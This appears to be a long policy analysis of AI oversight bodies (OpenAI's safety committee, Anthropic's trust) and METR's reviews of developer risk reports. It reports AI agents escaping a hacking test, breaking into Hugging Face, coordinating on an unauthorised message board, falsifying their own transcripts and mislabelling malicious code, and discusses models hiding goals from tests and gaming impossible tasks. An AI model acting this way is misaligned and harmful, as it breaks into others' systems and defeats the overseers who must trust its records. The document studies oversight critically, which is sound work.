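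As chair, Kolter may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything regularly shared with that board, plus anything else it receives about safety. But these rights depend on what reaches the directors. If staff discuss a worrying incident among themselves and leave it out of the board papers, observing meetings won't help him find it. The nonprofit can also ask for access to employees, research and models that it reasonably needs for its mission, and its board decides if the company disagrees about what is reasonable. This is a strong right, but to use it the committee must already know what to ask for.

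The same people fill most of the seats on the nonprofit's and the company's boards. By September 2026, Kolter was still the only director who served on the nonprofit's board alone. The other directors had to put the mission first on the nonprofit's board but balance it against shareholders' interests on the company's board, except on safety and security. They must take annual training on keeping these duties separate, but the company's own chief compliance officer delivers it with outside lawyers.

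The attorneys general saw this problem. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a promise that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners, found in its September compliance review that OpenAI had yet to name the second of these directors, with the deadline in late October. OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put each of them on both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

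Critics doubted from the start that this much overlap would allow real oversight. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, said in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* that the committee needed more independence. Route Fifty reported that OpenAI did not answer questions from the news organisation CalMatters about how it would protect the foundation's independence. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

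Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises. In California, the case would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's control or mission. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such a transaction, but that provision does not cover reviews of a decision to release a dangerous model.

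The memorandum gives members of the public no right to enforce it. But they elect the attorneys general of both states, so OpenAI's structure has an indirect link to voters of the kind that Sagar recognised in legislators. That link would work better if more information about these officials' meetings with the company were public. Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often they had met or what they had discussed.

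### The committee's record in 2026

Much of what outsiders know about how the committee has used its powers comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman over OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business. According to excerpts from the 12 May 2026 trial transcript published by Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said he had met no pushback.

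Sworn testimony is better evidence than a company's press release, and it answers part of Weissman's objection. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the excerpts do not show which models it delayed, for how long, or why. The lack of resistance could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that caused the company little difficulty.

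A harder case for the committee came in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but OpenAI had not released these models, and its employees made the important decisions during training and testing. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later.

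Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation afterwards. On a natural reading, a right to approve "actions relating to safety and security" covers the decision to restart a dangerous test. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right, or explained how it interprets those words. If the committee cannot intervene before a model's release, it cannot use its veto to prevent damage the model does in the laboratory.

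The committee's members are also part-time, and the critics found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Asked at the same trial whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A committee can supervise research without doing it, but four part-time directors without staff would have to rely on the company to tell them which of its thousands of test records to review.

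OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging when a model is safe enough to release, raises similar doubts about the committee's influence. OpenAI had promised to consider updating the framework at least once a year, and to add safeguards for the most dangerous category of model, called Critical, before building one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached Critical for cyberattacks. The framework still dated from April 2025 and did not mention the new corporate structure or the committee's power to stop a release.

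OpenAI had slowed its training in August and said that it would revise the framework. Not For Private Gain acknowledged this but objected that the safeguards should have come first. The committee may have pressed for an earlier revision and lost, agreed that OpenAI could go ahead without one, or not discussed the matter. The public record does not show which of these happened, though each would reflect differently on the committee's members.

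In late September OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them. The committee exists to make expensive decisions like this one, but the explanation came from management. The committee may have demanded the delay, or management may have acted before the committee needed to.

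OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, presents the withheld model and the pauses in training as evidence that the company is pacing itself. It also says that OpenAI's risk decisions "may be" overseen by the committee. Perhaps the wording is cautious only because routine decisions never reach board members. But two attorneys general negotiated the approval right, so readers need to know which decisions require approval.

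The company must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, with the first due around the end of October 2026. The memorandum does not require the committee to publish its own report. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the company's report to explain how often the committee had delayed a model, when it had learned of incidents and what staff it had. OpenAI could provide most of this information without disclosing any confidential safety data. For example, readers could learn something about the committee from the number of delayed releases, which would not reveal how to attack a model.

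### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees are one step further from the safety evidence, because their main power is to choose the people who oversee the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. The stock pays them nothing and they cannot sell it. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and that trustees have no financial stake in it.

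The trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board in May 2025. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. This is close to Mansbridge's selection model, since the trustees choose a director and then leave the decisions to that person.

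The trustees advise the company's leaders and are entitled to notice of some actions that could significantly change the company. Since April 2026 they have also been able to request outside reviews, which can give them safety evidence that management did not choose to send. But they have no direct power to block a model. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to work through the board.

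The trust does not fully control the directors linked to its stock, whom Anthropic's filing describes as a majority of the board. According to La Nación, the trust chooses three of the seven directors itself. Other shareholders elect three more, and the company's seven co-founders will dominate that vote through Founder LLC, which holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. La Nación expects the founders to control this committee.

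If the trustees concluded that Amodei was taking unacceptable risks and wanted the board to replace him, they could replace their own three directors with people who agreed. If the three directors whom the founders helped elect supported him, the seventh director would have the deciding vote. The trustees cannot remove that director without the consent of the nominating committee, which includes Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. The founders cannot install an ally on their own either, because the trust nominates the director. A stalemate would therefore favour the current director.

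The trust's power over the board made it possible to give an executive a say over the seventh director, because that power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, the exchange where it planned to list. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and The Standard reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

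Anthropic argues that the arrangement protects its mission from investors who want quick profits. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports the filing's warning that the structure may lead to decisions against shareholders' financial interests. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about investors, but it does little to address concerns about the founders, who run the company and would make the mistakes that a trust ought to catch.

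Shareholders may also be able to change the trust itself. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority could do so without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time. Anthropic saw this as a safeguard in case the experimental structure went wrong. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the company had published too little for anyone to tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. He later added that Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, reportedly held no voting shares and so would not count towards such a majority.

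The founders' votes change this risk. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the Class A shares, the kind on sale to the public, will together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, and the founders also own many of those shares. If a vote to change the trust counted shares in the same way, outside investors could not reach a majority without the founders. According to the filing, if the trust's stock disappeared or passed to someone who did not share the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. However, only shareholders could enforce the remaining balancing duty in court.

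### The trust's record in 2026

Several of the trustees changed in 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January and later stepped down to join Anthropic. The company announced the move publicly, and he could no longer vote as a trustee after he left. But a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even without owning shares. Anthropic could require trustees to wait a year before joining the company, as senior bank examiners must before working for a bank they supervised.

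Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, also joined the trust, followed in October by Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names the national security expert Richard Fontaine as another member. Shah, the chair, comes from global health. In 2024, Stein-Perlman had already worried that the trust was losing its AI safety specialists, after Paul Christiano left for the US government's AI safety institute and Jason Matheny left over a possible conflict of interest.

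Anthropic's trustees may not need to read training logs themselves if they can find directors who can. But in October 2026, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan comes from an industry with a lot of experience testing dangerous products, and both men can ask for expert help. Still, they would depend more on what specialists tell them than OpenAI's committee would, since its chair is a machine-learning researcher.

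It is harder to find out what the trustees did about the year's safety problems. CNA describes them as advising leadership on major decisions involving AI risks, but outsiders can see whom they appoint, not what they advise. In July, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. In February it had rewritten its safety policy, earlier versions of which required the board to consult the trust before making changes. A duty to consult gives the trustees a chance to object privately, but the public does not learn from it whether they objected or whether the board listened.

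Gadinis told La Nación that a stock market listing might help, because investors ask questions and companies have legal and commercial reasons to answer. He thought this incentive could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. But securities law mainly requires a company to disclose what matters to investors. A near miss that harmed nobody and cost little might never meet that standard, even though the public might want the trustees to ask about it.

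## METR's reviews of unpublished risk evidence, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee depend on company staff for most of what they know about safety problems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) sees the evidence more directly. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It began as the evaluations team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023, according to *Updates*, METR's list of its posts.

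METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people took it for an auditor. METR replied that it had not audited either model and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. It called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. They took place under nondisclosure agreements, METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would influence a release. OpenAI did not give the testers the final version of GPT-4 or let them train the model further, though more training might have revealed more of its abilities. These arrangements fell far short of the "public watchdog" role that the US Supreme Court assigned to company auditors in *Arthur Young*.

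### Three reviews of Anthropic's arguments

In 2025 Anthropic gave METR a task closer to an auditor's, asking it to read the full text of the company's risk report (a developer's own assessment of the risks from its models) and comment on it publicly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose.

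METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same risk from a later model, Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers whether Opus 4.6 could take over research from people and so lead to a catastrophe.

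| Review | What METR received | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Drafts of the report with and without the planned cuts; a draft internal review; sample data from tests of the model's behaviour; written answers, calls with staff and one interview to check the answers | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement |
| METR, March 2026 | The report with the five passages cut from the public version; a draft internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact passages or veto publication |
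| METR, May 2026 | A private supplement with an internal review, the questions from a staff survey and some results of monitoring for faster AI research; material from the March review | Could redact passages or veto publication |

For the 2025 review, METR had to rely on some facts it could not test, so it sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had not withheld any information that researchers would consider essential. METR asked Anthropic to show its employees the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

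METR also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview might expose a false answer if most of the staff knew the truth, but it is much less likely to expose one about something only a few people worked on.

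METR accomplished more by asking follow-up questions. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because Anthropic reads that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model that loses reward for writing them down may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the error to miscommunication inside the company. Someone with only the published report could not have found the error.

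METR acknowledged that it had to take many other answers on trust. For example, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, adjusted for better methods, but METR could not verify them directly. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the review.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low for Opus 4 and 4.1, and very low but not negligible for Opus 4.6. Its main disagreements were about how much Anthropic's tests could prove. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. In March METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. It added that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if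 the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist before the launch, when a review could still have affected the decision to release the model.

Readers of the 2025 review saw only the objections that remained at the end. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9, some of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the issues that were dropped. This improved its report, but readers couldn't see how weak the report's first draft had been. In 2026 METR began to publish two versions of each review, one of Anthropic's original report and one that accounted for the company's revisions. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended the first version. By comparing the two, readers can see that Anthropic's changes removed two significant issues and six minor ones, and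 can judge how far to trust a risk report that no outsider has reviewed.

METR also dropped some objections for reasons that stayed private. Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR complained that Anthropic had not analysed why. Anthropic then gave some explanation of the cause in private correspondence, and METR withdrew the complaint. METR notes this in its review, so the public knows that an explanation exists but not what it is.

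METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions to the public report. It considered what sort of material was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected METR's disagreements. In 2025 it accepted all of the redactions. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could assume that the rest was complete. In March 2026 METR checked Anthropic's stated reason for each of the five cuts. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm.

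These corrections are small, but a company is less able to use its labels as an excuse when it expects someone to check them. METR checked only text that Anthropic had written into the report and then removed. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the facts it shared in private correspondence. Under these rules, a company could keep an embarrassing fact out of the check on redactions by never putting it in the report.

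### Criticising an argument and building one

In its May 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it did not think Anthropic's report had established this.

Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" would not show that the chance was very low.

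Five employees had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, it disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR pointed out that the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing, and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of those conversations.

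METR could accept the conclusion despite rejecting the argument because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that without this evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

A reviewer who criticises a developer's argument works from the developer's own choice of risks and evidence. This takes less time than building an independent case, and it makes the company commit to reasons that people can later hold against it. But the reviewer may not notice a risk that the company left out, and can say that the argument is weak but not how large the danger is. To build an independent case, the reviewer has to decide which risks matter, work out what evidence would settle them and collect it. METR drew this distinction when it published its 2025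 review, and said it hoped to see independent assessments with similar access.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR attempted a review of four companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the terms, says the report is more than 300 pages long.

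Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chain of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then ran its own tests and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed the companies rather than a particular model, so it did not have to wait for a release and could repeat the exercise at intervals. This approach also covered systems that a developer uses only internally.

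METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. In its March review of Opus 4.6, by contrast, METR could not have published a finding that the model was dangerous if Anthropic had objected. Under the new terms, a company could remove a fact that supported a conclusion, but METR could still publish the conclusion with less evidence.

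In both March and May, METR wrote that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions. But Anthropic could still have vetoed a shorter review published on 20 October, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic made no redactions to that review. METR had agreed to it before Anthropic announced wider access, and expected different terms in future.

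METR acknowledged in a footnote to its summary that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw, along with its evidence, without the public finding out. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, the published report would still have named four participants. There is no sign that this happened, but these terms would have kept it hidden. US company auditors, by contrast, must report some illegal acts even if they resign.

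The option to leave silently also gives some leverage to the companies that stay. Until a company approved its facts, both sides knew that a hard argument over one of them could lead the company to leave, and METR would lose the whole case study. But without this option, four competitors might not have given the same outsiders access, and METR had no legal power to make them.

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for risk assessments. However, METR said that its need for good relations with companies had influenced the terms and some smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. Omitting weak claims is normally good practice, but METR mentions omitting only unflattering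 ones. If it kept equally weak claims that were flattering, the report would be too kind overall, even if every sentence in it was accurate.

Without comparisons between companies, a reader can still learn whether the industry as a whole has a problem, but a legislator can't tell which company to question first.

### What a redaction statement leaves out

METR begins its reports with a redaction statement, a public note on whether the information that companies removed mattered to METR's conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that none of the removed information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. It added that this was a subjective judgment, and that the text does not mark where companies removed several interesting details supporting its main claims.

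In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because its training and abilities were so similar to those of Opus 4.5. METR disagreed, partly because Anthropic had privately told it about changes in the scale and method of training. During Anthropic's review before publication, METR reworded its objection to reveal less about those changes. In the published version, METR wrote that they were "plausibly significant enough" to prevent it from drawing strong assurance from Opus 4.5's behaviour. METR disclosed the rewording and stated that the missing information was not essential to any of its major conclusions. Such a statement can be true and still leave readers without information they need.

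There is no reason to doubt this, since METR had classed the objection as minor and its verdict on Opus 4.6 drew on a lot of other evidence. But some readers may distrust tests of a model's behaviour and think that similarity to an older model with a good record is the best evidence available. They need to know how much changed. A doubling in the scale of training would lead them to a quite different conclusion from a twentyfold increase, and METR's sentence is compatible with either. METR did not need to publish the figure to support its own argument, but a range, such as "between two and five times", might have helped these readers without telling competitors much.

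This problem is worse in a field where experts disagree about which evidence counts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving personal views, argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. If she is right, other experts should be able to check a reviewer's decision that a missing fact was unimportant.

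A redaction statement is more useful when the reviewer admits that something important is missing. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, together with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. It disclosed that some of the findings that most informed its view of the risk were missing, in a passage quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the post, thezvi complains that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

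Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but outsiders cannot evaluate it without seeing the details. They know which conclusions they are taking on METR's word, however, and could ask for a second reviewer to examine the same material.

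### How METR keeps developers' secrets

Developers would not share much with an evaluator that leaked their information. In February 2026 METR described a confidentiality policy that sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed, meaning only certain people inside METR may see it. Documents and chat channels are labeled with these levels, so staff do not have to remember what is secret. The policy covers information about METR's relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding, as well as about the models.

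METR applies its strictest confidentiality rules to unreleased models. It gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and calls the developer the "playful-panda lab". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating the model can see what it writes, and they work on a separate, secret copy of METR's testing code. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

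Some of the slips it warns about are easy to overlook. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a conference room, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal what the bettor has seen. Staff also have to be careful about saying that METR does *not* have access to a model, because if they said so whenever it was true, people would take a refusal to answer as a yes. Refusing every time is safe, but it prevents the public from finding out from METR's staff whether any outsider is looking at a new model. A developer can lift this restriction, as Anthropic did when it let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report.

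Siloing also lowers the quality of a review, because colleagues who have not seen the evidence cannot point out mistakes. Only a small team at METR could read Anthropic's material at the start of the 2025 review, though the rest of its core staff could discuss it later. Still, the companies' caution is reasonable. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later systematically probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

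The policy also requires METR's employees to base their comments about developers on public information. For example, they can point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a particular component. They are asked to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain capability, except in official communications. Without these limits, a listener could guess at secrets from an offhand remark. But an employee who has seen something alarming at a company cannot warn people about it in an interview or a blog post. The warning has to go into an official METR report, on whatever terms METR has agreed with the company.

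## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

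This investigation concerned harm that had already happened, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic concerned harm that a model might do in future. OpenAI invited three people to study the models' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. METR took no fee, though OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

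### What OpenAI asked them to examine

OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment on 29 July and said the assessment would inform the company's own report. The same day, OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed.

The last of these questions, which OpenAI added, was reasonable. The makers of the test, ExploitGym, estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. The reviewers concluded that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat. But none of the seven questions was about OpenAI's own conduct. The reviewers could not assess its safeguards, its plans to prevent another break-in, or the full extent of this one. They also could not investigate how training had produced the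 behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued that a thorough inquiry should do this, for example by searching the training data for similar incidents.

Accounts differ on which dates OpenAI allowed the reviewers to study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited them to 7–13 July. In a letter to the company on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. According to Wijk and colleagues, the official period began on 26 June, earlier than Fortune reported, but nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later.

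OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the software store the agents later used to communicate. The reviewers did not have permission to check this. They could check the end date, because their records and Hugging Face's account both indicated that the agents lost access on 13 July.

OpenAI's report traced the behaviour back to May, before that period, according to CyberScoop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company admitted in the report that it had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but no outsider checked its account of what it knew and when. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, although OpenAI read several drafts of theirs.

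### Two days that became six

The reviewers worked mainly from transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the reviewers back twice.

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | Share of the agents' activity in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; 150,000 message-board entries, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Unknown |
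| 5–6 August | More time with the same material and answers about how staff had selected it | About 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had assembled the first transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. This is a sensible way to find the agents that took those steps, but it can miss an agent that did something nobody thought to search for.

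During the second visit, the reviewers found a way to measure how incomplete the set of transcripts was. An agent must have written each message on the board, so a complete set would include the transcript of every message's author. The reviewers sampled 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and found the author for only three of those 15. On its own, this small sample is consistent with the transcripts containing the author for anywhere from about 4% to 48% of all messages about the attack. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack. It traced 25% of them to their authors and, allowing for authors the search had missed, estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

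Gaps of this size limit what a reviewer can rule out. If reviewers have a random 30% of the records and an important event appears in only one record, they have a 70% chance of missing it. If the event appears in three records, they still have about a 34% chance of missing it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With 90% of the records, these chances fall to 10% and 0.1%. But if a company or a keyword search chose the records, the gaps are not random, and reviewers cannot calculate the chance of missing something or certify that nothing happened beyond what they read.

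The inquiry's answers on concealment and cooperation would have been considerably worse if it had ended after two days. The reviewers did not learn until their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. They eventually found such falsifications in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. They also learned that a word they had taken for a stage in a project was part of the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

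On 3 August, the reviewers asked for a broader set of records but offered to continue without it if they could describe in their report what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting the rest would take substantial time. On 7 August, the reviewers submitted a draft stating that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed this and invited them back to see a fuller set.

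OpenAI may simply have wanted a more accurate account, since its own investigation was still under way. But the reviewers' right to describe the gaps probably helped. It worked much like an auditor's power to issue a qualified opinion, which a company can avoid by supplying the missing evidence.

With the fuller set, the reviewers tried to trace another 100 messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and at least a likely author for six more, but could not explain the last one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Because parts of some transcripts were missing, they estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

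The reviewers still depended on OpenAI for some facts. They could request records but not search the company's systems, and they had to rely on its statement that nobody had redacted the transcripts. The limit on dates also weakened their evidence about the period they could study. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and by then agents had gained enough control of the system to alter or delete old messages. The reviewers thought this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from after 13 July to check.

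### Using AI to read the evidence

The three reviewers could not read all this material in six days, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and the rest ran on the unreleased research model.

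The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the reviewers struggled to check them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In an August post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

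Some of the errors favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers had a second analysis agent check the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The reviewers found no example of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

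Wijk and colleagues thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they said they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. A rival company's model would have had less connection to the incident, but OpenAI would have had to send its confidential logs to a competitor. A freely downloadable model running on OpenAI's own computers could avoid both problems, if it were capable enough to do the work.

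Some of the reviewers' findings depend more on the AI's judgment than others. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files largely by searching for patterns in the text. Their estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack comes from an AI classification of the transcripts. The least certain findings are those that something did not happen, such as the finding that no agent tried to warn a human. The AI search that found 96 transcripts with falsified entries missed several cases that the reviewers found in other ways, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

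### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. Such restrictions are not unusual. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent.

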